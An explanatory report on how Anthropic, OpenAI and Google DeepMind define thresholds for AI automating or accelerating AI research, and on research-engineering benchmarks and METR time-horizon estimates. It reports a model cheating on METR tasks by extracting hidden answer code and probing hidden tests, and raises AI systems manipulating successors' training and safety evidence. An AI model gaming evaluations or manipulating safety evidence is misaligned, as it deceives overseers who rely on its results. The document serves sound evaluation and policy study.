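# How AI developers judge whether AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research

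## What the thresholds say and what crossing them would mean

AI research and development (AI research, for short) is the work of making AI systems more capable. Typically, someone at an AI company picks an idea, such as a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, tries the idea on a small model, reads the results and decides whether to use it in the next large training run. Colleagues collect training data, write the software that spreads a run over thousands of chips, watch the runs for faults and build the tests that compare the new model with the old one. Much of this work is programming, which AI models are good at. Some of it is judging which experiments should get scarce computing power, and it is harder to say how good models are at that.

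Several developers, including Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), have set thresholds for the point at which AI could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The thresholds are part of voluntary safety policies, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies were founded on the promise that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company will put stated safeguards in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. A company's formal decision on whether a threshold has been reached is called a threshold determination. These determinations have proved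 hard to make, partly because of how the thresholds are worded.

### Why automated AI research counts as a danger sign

Most of the dangers in these policies are things somebody could do with a model, such as build a biological weapon. Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it would bring all the other capabilities sooner. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that every other threat on its list develops very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than the company's present oversight could find and deal with them, and that people might lose control of the AI system itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the capability could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks.

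A model that does AI research could also be a danger itself, because it helps to build its successor. Anthropic points out that AI systems in heavy use at an AI company would have the opportunity to manipulate how later systems are trained and the evidence about their safety. Manipulated evidence could also affect decisions about whether a threshold has been crossed, because an AI system may by then have done much of the analysis behind them.

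### Anthropic's thresholds of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic worded its threshold in five ways between October 2024 and July 2026. Under the first wording, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would meet the threshold if it could either do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split automation and acceleration into separate thresholds. A model would meet the first, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The second, AI R&D-5, is for dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. Anthropic would count it as met if it observed or projected that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it did in an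 average two-year period between early 2018 and early 2024.

Effective compute combines gains from better methods and bigger computers on one scale. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, the developer has gained as much as if it had doubled its computing power. Anthropic defined effective compute as having risen by a factor of K when a newly trained model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old model would have done with K times the training compute.

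Anthropic got its yearly rate by multiplying three estimates for the period. The computing power used to train the leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, contributed a factor of 3.

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 per year

Growth of this kind compounds. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g × g, or g², in two. Fitting two years into one therefore means squaring the yearly factor:

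35² = 1,225, which Anthropic gives as about 1,000

Doubling the speed of progress means halving the time effective compute takes to double. At the old rate of 35 times a year, it doubles about every ten weeks, and at the threshold it would double about every five. A company that achieved a factor of 70 in one year would be moving only about 20% faster, because that much growth takes 1.2 years at the old rate.

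The calculation's inputs are uncertain. Anthropic marked the factor of 3 as an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure were 2, the threshold would be a growth factor of about 550, and if it were 4, about 2,200. The calculation also doesn't match Anthropic's definition of effective compute, which is based on the performance of a model fresh from its main training run. The third factor is an improvement made after that run, even though Anthropic said in the same policy that it had no metric for such improvements. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and warned that it might replace the concept. By 2026 the threshold was no longer based on effective compute.

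### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite released in February, dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic had said that its main concern at that level was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. The new version gave sabotage its own threshold, which depends on how much a company relies on its AI systems and what they have access to. It kept only one threshold for AI research, which Anthropic would consider met once it judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

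Readers found two meanings in that phrase. It could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast, or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Anthropic (2026) explained in April, in the notes on its policy's history, that it had meant the former. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then set out two separate ways to meet the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
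- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research. For this Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as against more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

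The first route is far more demanding than the old entry-level threshold because it includes the company's most senior scientist. The second still squares the normal yearly rate, but with rounder numbers. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of 9, and a year of doubled progress brings a factor of 81. Anthropic adds that doubling progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

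The same example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that AI speeds up algorithmic progress but doesn't increase the supply of chips. Computing power still contributes a factor of 3, so algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, the part that researchers can influence. With the 2025 figures, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast.

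Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, closes a loophole in the April comparison. If a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress but help from AI kept it level, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. That would meet the first condition of April's second route, even though progress had not sped up. Anthropic decided that this should not count, so the rate must now also be double the fastest that the company has seen over an extended period (at least three generations of models) before AI contributed much. The July text also describes the trend as likely to lead to greater acceleration, where the April text described it as possibly doing so. Anthropic's reason is that if other factors are slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, the balance may continue. The company wants to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems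 build better AI systems that do the same again, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic can judge the threshold crossed before a full year of doubled progress has passed. The April and July 2026 wordings allow it to "expect" a doubling as well as observe one, and the 2025 text similarly allowed it to rely on a projection.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

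OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its impact equals that of "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI intends this level to give early warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, while there is time to invest in safety research and security. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the level reasonable, arguing that models below it are not frightening in this respect.

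Critical, the upper level, stands for fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two indicators for it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. This fivefold speedup is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, and some critics doubt that anybody could measure it. If a normal year's progress is a factor of 9, Anthropic's illustrative figure, then two years of progress in one year is a factor of 81, and five years of progress in one year is a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000.

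Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, the levels for machine-learning research (the company's name for AI research) concern models that can substantially accelerate AI development and models that can automate it. Below each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold, meant to go off early enough that a model does not reach the critical level between assessments.

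Developers differ considerably in what they must do after a model meets a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required strong protection against theft of the model and a written case that the company had contained the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Its 2026 policy lists plans such as ambitious security projects, full logging of critical AI development, and risk reports with outside review. OpenAI must tighten security at its High threshold and halt further development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind may continue development under adequate security, but must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways.

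### Capability, productivity and pace

Between them, the thresholds refer to three different things. One is capability, or what a model can do when given the work. Another is productivity, or how much more staff get done with the model than without it. The third is pace, or how fast AI systems improve, whether at one company or across the whole field. One may rise without the others. A model may be able to do work that nobody gives it, and staff may get more done without the next model arriving any sooner. Over a long enough period, perhaps all three rise together.

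A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. It could do everything a junior researcher does while AI progress continues at its old speed. This could happen if junior work was never what held the company back, for instance because every experiment has to wait for chips. AI could also double the pace of progress without fully automating any job. The model might do four fifths of everyone's work, from the intern's to the chief scientist's, and leave each of them a fifth that only a person can do.

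| Threshold | What it refers to | Junior work automated, pace unchanged | Pace doubled, no job fully automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025, entry-level researcher | Capability | Met | Not met |
| Anthropic, 2025, acceleration | Pace | Not met | Met |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability of replacing all research staff, or pace | Not met | Met, if further acceleration looks likely |
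| OpenAI, High | Productivity | Unclear | Probably met |
| OpenAI, Critical | Capability, or pace | Not met | Not met, since the pace must be five times as fast |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration and automation | Pace and capability | Probably not met | Acceleration probably met, automation not |

The first case shows why the March 2025 split was worth making. Under the October 2024 wording, a company with a very good automated junior and no change in speed would have met the same threshold as a company in the middle of a runaway acceleration. It is also unclear whether the model in this case would reach OpenAI's High level. A mid-career engineer can do things that a junior cannot, so the model might fall short for that reason alone, unless the number of copies and their speed make up the difference. And if "impact" means what the company achieves, rather than what each researcher gets done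 in a day, a model that leaves the pace unchanged has arguably had little impact.

The second case, in which AI speeds up research without automating any one job, is more worrying because a company watching for an automated job would miss it. A tool that helps everybody with most of their work could double the pace of research before it can do anybody's work from start to finish. The acceleration could therefore come before the automated entry-level researcher, although the labels AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 suggest the opposite order.

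A variant of the second case shows a gap in the 2025 text. Suppose the doubling happens because developers buy far more chips, while AI does little of the research. The acceleration threshold's heading refers to a model's ability to cause the acceleration, but the numerical test under it depends only on the growth of effective compute, so a large enough order of chips would satisfy it. Anthropic's wording has excluded this case since April 2026, but the company must now work out how much of any acceleration is due to AI, a task known as attribution.

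### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling a threshold out means showing that a model or a company has not met it, and ruling it in means showing that it has. A company can easily be unable to do either, so failing to rule a threshold out does not rule it in.

Anthropic's earlier policies required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic foresaw that this might produce a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out that they had reached it. The rule is sensible for safety because it errs on the side of caution, but it also means that a company's use of the safeguards for a threshold does not show that it has evidence a model reached that threshold.

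By February 2026 that period had arrived. Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in the post introducing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity", using biology as the example. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that it was high either. Slower studies did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models were out by the time they finished. OpenAI reached a similar position on cyberattacks in 2026, announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level, which is a weaker claim than saying that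 a model had reached it.

One consistent failure is enough to show that a model has not crossed a capability threshold. If a junior researcher's job includes keeping a week-long experiment on course, for example, a model that reliably loses track after a day cannot do the job. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold requires something close to proof that it can do every part of the job, including parts that nobody thought to test, so a high score on a sample of tasks is not enough. The most convincing evidence would be a company handing the whole job to the model for months without anyone needing to step in. For the 2026 version of the threshold, in which AI replaces all research staff, the company would also need to show that the AI cost no more than five times as much as the staff.

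OpenAI's High level requires comparing researchers who have the model with how the same researchers would do with 2024 tools. If the model hardly helped, OpenAI could rule the level out. To rule it in, OpenAI would have to know how much the model helps and how much it would have helped to give every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The second quantity is hypothetical, so someone has to estimate it before the two can be compared. The 2024 baseline also gets harder to reconstruct each year, as people forget how they worked without AI and take on projects they would not have tried then.

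The pace threshold may be the easiest of the three to rule out. If the pace of progress has clearly not doubled, the observed half of Anthropic's condition fails, though the company must still have grounds for not expecting a doubling soon. To show that the threshold has been crossed, Anthropic needs a measured or forecast rate of progress, a baseline from before AI contributed much, and an account of the cause. Under its own standard, it must observe or expect the doubling, but it needs only a plausible case that automation contributed substantially. No test of a single model can supply any of this by itself, but a record of the company's own progress can. Google DeepMind has a good argument for using such a record, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use its models for AI research. With weapons or hacking, outsiders may work harder than the company's assessors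 did to draw out a dangerous ability, so a poor in-house result is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Developers first tried to rule the thresholds out with a much easier test. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic accepted a single checkpoint as sufficient for this. If a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours, Anthropic concluded that it had met neither the entry-level researcher threshold nor the acceleration threshold. Failing the checkpoint is strong evidence that a model cannot replace an entry-level researcher, because junior researchers do such tasks routinely. Using it to rule out acceleration assumes that a model that cannot do these tasks alone also cannot double the pace of a whole field by helping people with smaller ones. That was probably true of the models of 2024. Passing the checkpoint shows only that a model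 can do some programming tasks of this length, and Anthropic planned to begin testing for the thresholds themselves once a model passed.

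## Research-engineering task suites and their human baselines

A task suite is a fixed set of research or engineering tasks with automatic or rubric scoring. A model's score on one means little without a human baseline, the score that skilled people reach on the same tasks in a stated time. Baselines are expensive because they require paying specialists for days of work, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) points out that few tests of AI agents have them. Developers also have private suites, but three public ones, RE-Bench, PaperBench and MLE-bench, illustrate different ways to compare models with people.

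### RE-Bench

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, released RE-Bench, a set of seven environments, in November 2024. Each environment is a computer set up for one task, with instructions, starting code, graphics processors and a scoring program. Each task is to improve a number. In two environments the number is a running time, and in three it depends on a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. In the other two it is a success rate, such as how often a small chatbot wins comparisons with two others.

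The environment closest to the work of an AI laboratory is probably the scaling-law experiment, in which the solver has to plan a training run that is too large to try out. The run may use 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Within that limit, a wider model can train for fewer steps, and the solver must find the combination of width and steps with the lowest loss. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the solver may experiment only with training runs of less than 10¹⁶ operations, a fiftieth of the target. A sensible approach is to train many small models, compare their losses to see how the best width changes with the computing budget, and extend that pattern to the target.

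The solver then submits a width, a number of steps and a prediction of the loss. The scoring program adds the loss of the chosen configuration to the error in the prediction, and a lower score is better. For example, if the configuration has a loss of 3.5 and the solver predicted 3.3, the score is 3.7. The solver cannot check the answer by running the configuration, whereas in the tasks about speed, the solver can time the code and try again.

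For the human baseline, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. METR told the experts to get the best score they could in that time and paid bonuses for good results. They could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than people would reach without AI.

Raw scores come in seconds, losses and percentages. METR puts them on a common scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution, which METR prepared itself, scores 1:

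normalised score = (raw score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

For running times, the raw score is the logarithm of the time. Suppose the starting script takes 400 seconds and scores 0, while the reference solution takes 100 seconds and scores 1. The reference solution halves the time twice, so a solver who halves it once, to 200 seconds, scores 0.5. Solvers can also score higher than the reference solution, and a time of 50 seconds would score 1.5. Of the expert attempts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

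Whether human experts or AI agents scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours each, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped them greatly when time was short, but they gained less than the experts from extra time.

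The 32 hours were split into separate attempts, and only the best one counted. Four people each spending an eight-hour day on a problem is different from one person spending four days on it, so RE-Bench provides no direct evidence about projects longer than eight hours. It was still good evidence for ruling out the entry-level researcher threshold in 2024, because the agents were already falling behind people within a day.

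### PaperBench and MLE-bench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether agents can replicate published AI research. It used 20 papers that had earned special recognition at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent gets a paper and has to write all the code itself, run the experiments and reproduce the results.

No simple program can score a replication, so the team wrote a rubric for each paper with the help of its authors. The rubric is a tree that splits the replication into large parts, those into smaller ones, and so on down to items that a grader can mark as done or not done. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these items, or about 416 per paper. A language model marks them, and the score for each part is a weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose that writing the code has a weight of 2, and running it and matching the results have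 a weight of 1 each. An agent that does 60% of the coding items, 20% of the running items and none of the results items scores (2 × 0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 35%. An agent can therefore get a respectable score without reproducing any findings. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, leaves out the experiments. It assesses whether the code is correct without running it, according to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025).

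In the first tests, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. For the human baseline, OpenAI recruited people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. On a subset of three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Here too, the AI led early on, and the people overtook it after about a day. Two of the agents in the first tests improved little after the first hour.

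*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given set of data. Each competition already had a public leaderboard, which made the human baseline cheaper because OpenAI did not need to hire anyone. The engineers chose the competitions by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). The problems range from ones that take a person under two hours to ones that take more than ten, according to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026). An agent gets the problem description and the data, and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have been high enough on the human leaderboard. In the first tests, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview with a program called AIDE, won at least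 a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

A Kaggle leaderboard is a much less controlled baseline than RE-Bench's. The competitors usually had weeks or months, they chose to enter, and nobody recorded how many hours they worked. Many also published their solutions afterwards, and models may have been trained on these, a possibility Chan and colleagues investigated. *FML-bench* (2025) objects that MLE-bench emphasises managing data, organising experiments and formatting submissions so heavily that it may distract from the understanding of machine learning. That is a fair criticism of a test of research talent, but it matters less for the entry-level researcher threshold, because junior staff do plenty of this work.

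Scores on these suites also depend on the scaffold, the software (such as AIDE) that gives a model tools and decides what it sees next. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can perform very differently on machine-learning engineering tasks under different scaffolds. A low score may therefore only reflect a poor choice of scaffold, which weakens the case for concluding that the model hasn't reached a capability threshold.

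These first scores come from models that were two years or more behind the best by late 2026, and most of the evidence on newer models is reported in a different unit.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 21% on PaperBench cannot be compared directly with a medal rate of 16.9% on MLE-bench, and neither measures how large a task the model can complete. Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring models by human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half of the time, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

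METR started with 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 97 from its broader HCAST suite, and 66 that take a person less than a minute. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. To find the length of a task, METR has several people try it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, and a model succeeds on one if it reaches the average score of the people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

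Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Both are fitted to the recorded successes and failures. Each task in a large family of similar tasks counts for less, so that twenty versions of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

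Suppose a model's best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 0.7. The model has a 50% chance of completing an hour-long task, which is exactly at its horizon. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter, which makes the exponent −1.4 and the chance 80%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 20%, and at 16 hours it is 6%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 12-hour horizon can do tasks of only two to three hours with 80% reliability, which would be worryingly low for an employee.

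A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a certain length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The failures are therefore partly predictable, and a company could learn which tasks to keep for people.

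The human times are less reliable than the curve. METR's contractors average about five years' experience, but they are new to the code they work on. Kwa and colleagues compared them with METR's own staff on a handful of real problems in METR's software. The staff who maintained the software were 5 to 18 times as fast. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. On those figures, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours might take a researcher who knows the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The sample is tiny, but the difference matters for the entry-level researcher threshold, because even a junior employee knows the company's code after a few months.

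There is also an error in the other direction, because only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and about half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed. If the people who would have needed longest gave up, the tasks are longer than METR's estimates and the horizons understate the models' abilities. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for models, and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours a task. They think this is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

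### Estimates for 2026 models

The first horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, which gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old suite. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, so the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. The estimates below all use the new suite and include 95% confidence intervals.

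| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 | beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |

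RE-Bench's tasks count as eight hours long, so the estimate for Opus 4.6 implies that it would match the eight-hour human score on more than half of its attempts at tasks of that length. The agents of 2024 did that well against humans only when the comparison was limited to two hours.

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times its lower end. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher's account of a forecast that progress had overtaken within weeks, explains why the interval is so wide. The suite has few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do so much of the suite that the remaining tasks hardly distinguish one level of ability from another. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and another success on a two-minute task adds almost no information. If a model solved every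 task, the fitted horizon would be infinite.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. A single long task that is easier than its labeled length suggests, or that has a broken scoring program, can therefore change the result substantially. When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that no measurement above 16 hours was reliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is best read as the limit of what those tasks can measure.

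METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for their results to distinguish them. METR could add longer tasks, but human baselines for them would take many hours to collect. Having two people attempt each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the baselines in the original study. If half the attempts failed, as before, METR would need about 8,000 hours to get two successful completion times per task.

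By June, cheating had become a second problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it made trial submissions designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of 11.3 hours counts these runs as failures. It rises above 270 hours if they count as successes, and is 71 hours if they are excluded, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since an employer would treat a researcher's faked results the same way, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

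The width of these intervals makes it hard to rule out a capability, because that depends on the upper end. The lower end, about five hours for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is good evidence that these models can do substantial software tasks. The upper ends, 66 and 40 hours respectively, don't rule out that the models can complete a week-long task half the time. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level. But because the time horizon was inconclusive, METR relied on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to assess the model's general ability.

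Adding longer tasks to a suite might not help as much as it seems, because equal proportional increases in length need not bring equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for models as they get longer for people. They found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are factors of ten. One likely reason is that people spend much of a short task reading the instructions, between a quarter and three quarters of the time in the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks of more than 30 hours should follow the pattern of shorter ones. If difficulty barely increased over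 some range of those lengths too, horizons would rise sharply without much change in ability.

### What the suites leave out

The suites represent the middle of a research project well, when somebody already knows what to build and has to get it working. They cover writing, debugging and speeding up code, and training and tuning small models. The scaling-law task and PaperBench also require some interpretation of results. But none of the suites tests whether a model can pick a question worth the computing power, because RE-Bench provides the number to improve, PaperBench provides the finished paper to replicate, and MLE-bench provides the measure of success.

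Research-engineering tasks are tidier than real research largely because they are scored automatically. A program can only score a task with a clear goal, and real research goals are often unclear until the work is well under way. Kwa and colleagues list other ways in which METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. No other people or agents are involved, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, few tasks require managing a scarce resource, and nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it. At an AI company, several teams may be editing the same code while competing for the same chips. The researchers rated their longer tasks for this kind of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of equal length, though they were improving at a similar rate on both. METR later found that models also succeeded substantially less often when people judged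 the work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it.

The suite's tasks are also too short. The longest take about 30 hours, while a month of full-time work is about 167. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as a milestone partly because new employees need about that long to learn how a company works and become useful. Separate tasks whose instructions contain everything the solver needs cannot show whether a model would learn on the job in the same way.

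Models can now do some much longer work, as long as progress is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents that completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a test that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They have recreated programs that would take a person weeks. They can compare their version with the original at every step, which a researcher with a new idea cannot do. The same agents were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement.

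METR has since tried to test judgement more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on a new set of tasks, many far longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one task was to design a new test of AI models, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful. Designing such tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so this is better evidence against full automation than a middling score on another coding suite would be. But expert staff had to spend time marking the results, and their verdict depends on what METR finds useful.

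The meaning of a human baseline is changing too, because skilled people now rarely work without AI. In *AppSci-Bench*, where the task is to build and improve AI agents for a business, two people attempted each task with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and a soft limit of four hours. The benchmark's own agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. Two people per task is a small sample, but comparing AI alone with people using AI is the right way to judge automation, because a company still has a reason to employ a person who does better with AI than the AI does alone.

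## Developers' own test results and what saturation left unanswered

Anthropic based its first threshold determinations largely on tests it had built itself, and published the scores in its system cards, the documents that describe a model at release. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 failed most of these tests, which made the determination easy. Nine months later Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them, and Anthropic said it would probably stop using them.

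### Anthropic's first suite

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two internal suites. The first has six kinds of task:

- **Kernel optimisation.** A kernel is a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. The model gets a slow one and has to make it faster.
- **Time-series forecasting.** The model builds a forecasting system. Its score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.
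- **Text-based reinforcement learning.** The model writes software around a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, to help it do better at a text-based task.
- **Language-model training.** The model speeds up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor.
- **Quadruped.** The model trains a controller for a simulated four-legged robot.
- **Novel compiler.** The model gets the specification of an unfamiliar programming language and some test cases, and writes a compiler, the program that turns code in that language into something a computer can run.

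Anthropic set most of the pass marks by comparison with an expert's solution, and estimated how long an expert would need to reach them. On the kernel task, it estimated about one hour for a fourfold speedup and about eight hours for a 200-fold speedup. It later estimated 40 hours for a 300-fold speedup. By these estimates, an expert would get most of the gain on the first day. Near the top of the scale, a model whose program runs 50% faster would therefore match a week of expert work instead of a day.

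The table gives the marks and the scores from three 2025 system cards. Most of the scores for the first suite are from each model's best run.

| Task | Pass mark | Expert time | Opus 4 (May) | Sonnet 4.5 (September) | Opus 4.5 (November) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel, hard variant | 100× faster | 1 to 8 hours | 49× | 109× | 252× |
| Forecasting, easy variant | error of 5.8 | 4 hours | 6.02 | 5.91 | 5.66 |
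| Forecasting, hard variant | error of 5.3 | – | 6.15 | 5.30 | 5.71 |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.625 | 0.850 | 0.975 |
| Language-model training | 4× faster | 4 to 8 hours | 3.0× | 5.5× | 16.5× |
| Quadruped | 1 | 4 hours | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Compiler, basic tests | 90% | – | 64% | 82% | 94% |
| Compiler, complex tests | 90% | 40 hours | 9% | 30% | 69% |
| Second suite | 0.6 | – | 0.355 | 0.514 | 0.604 |

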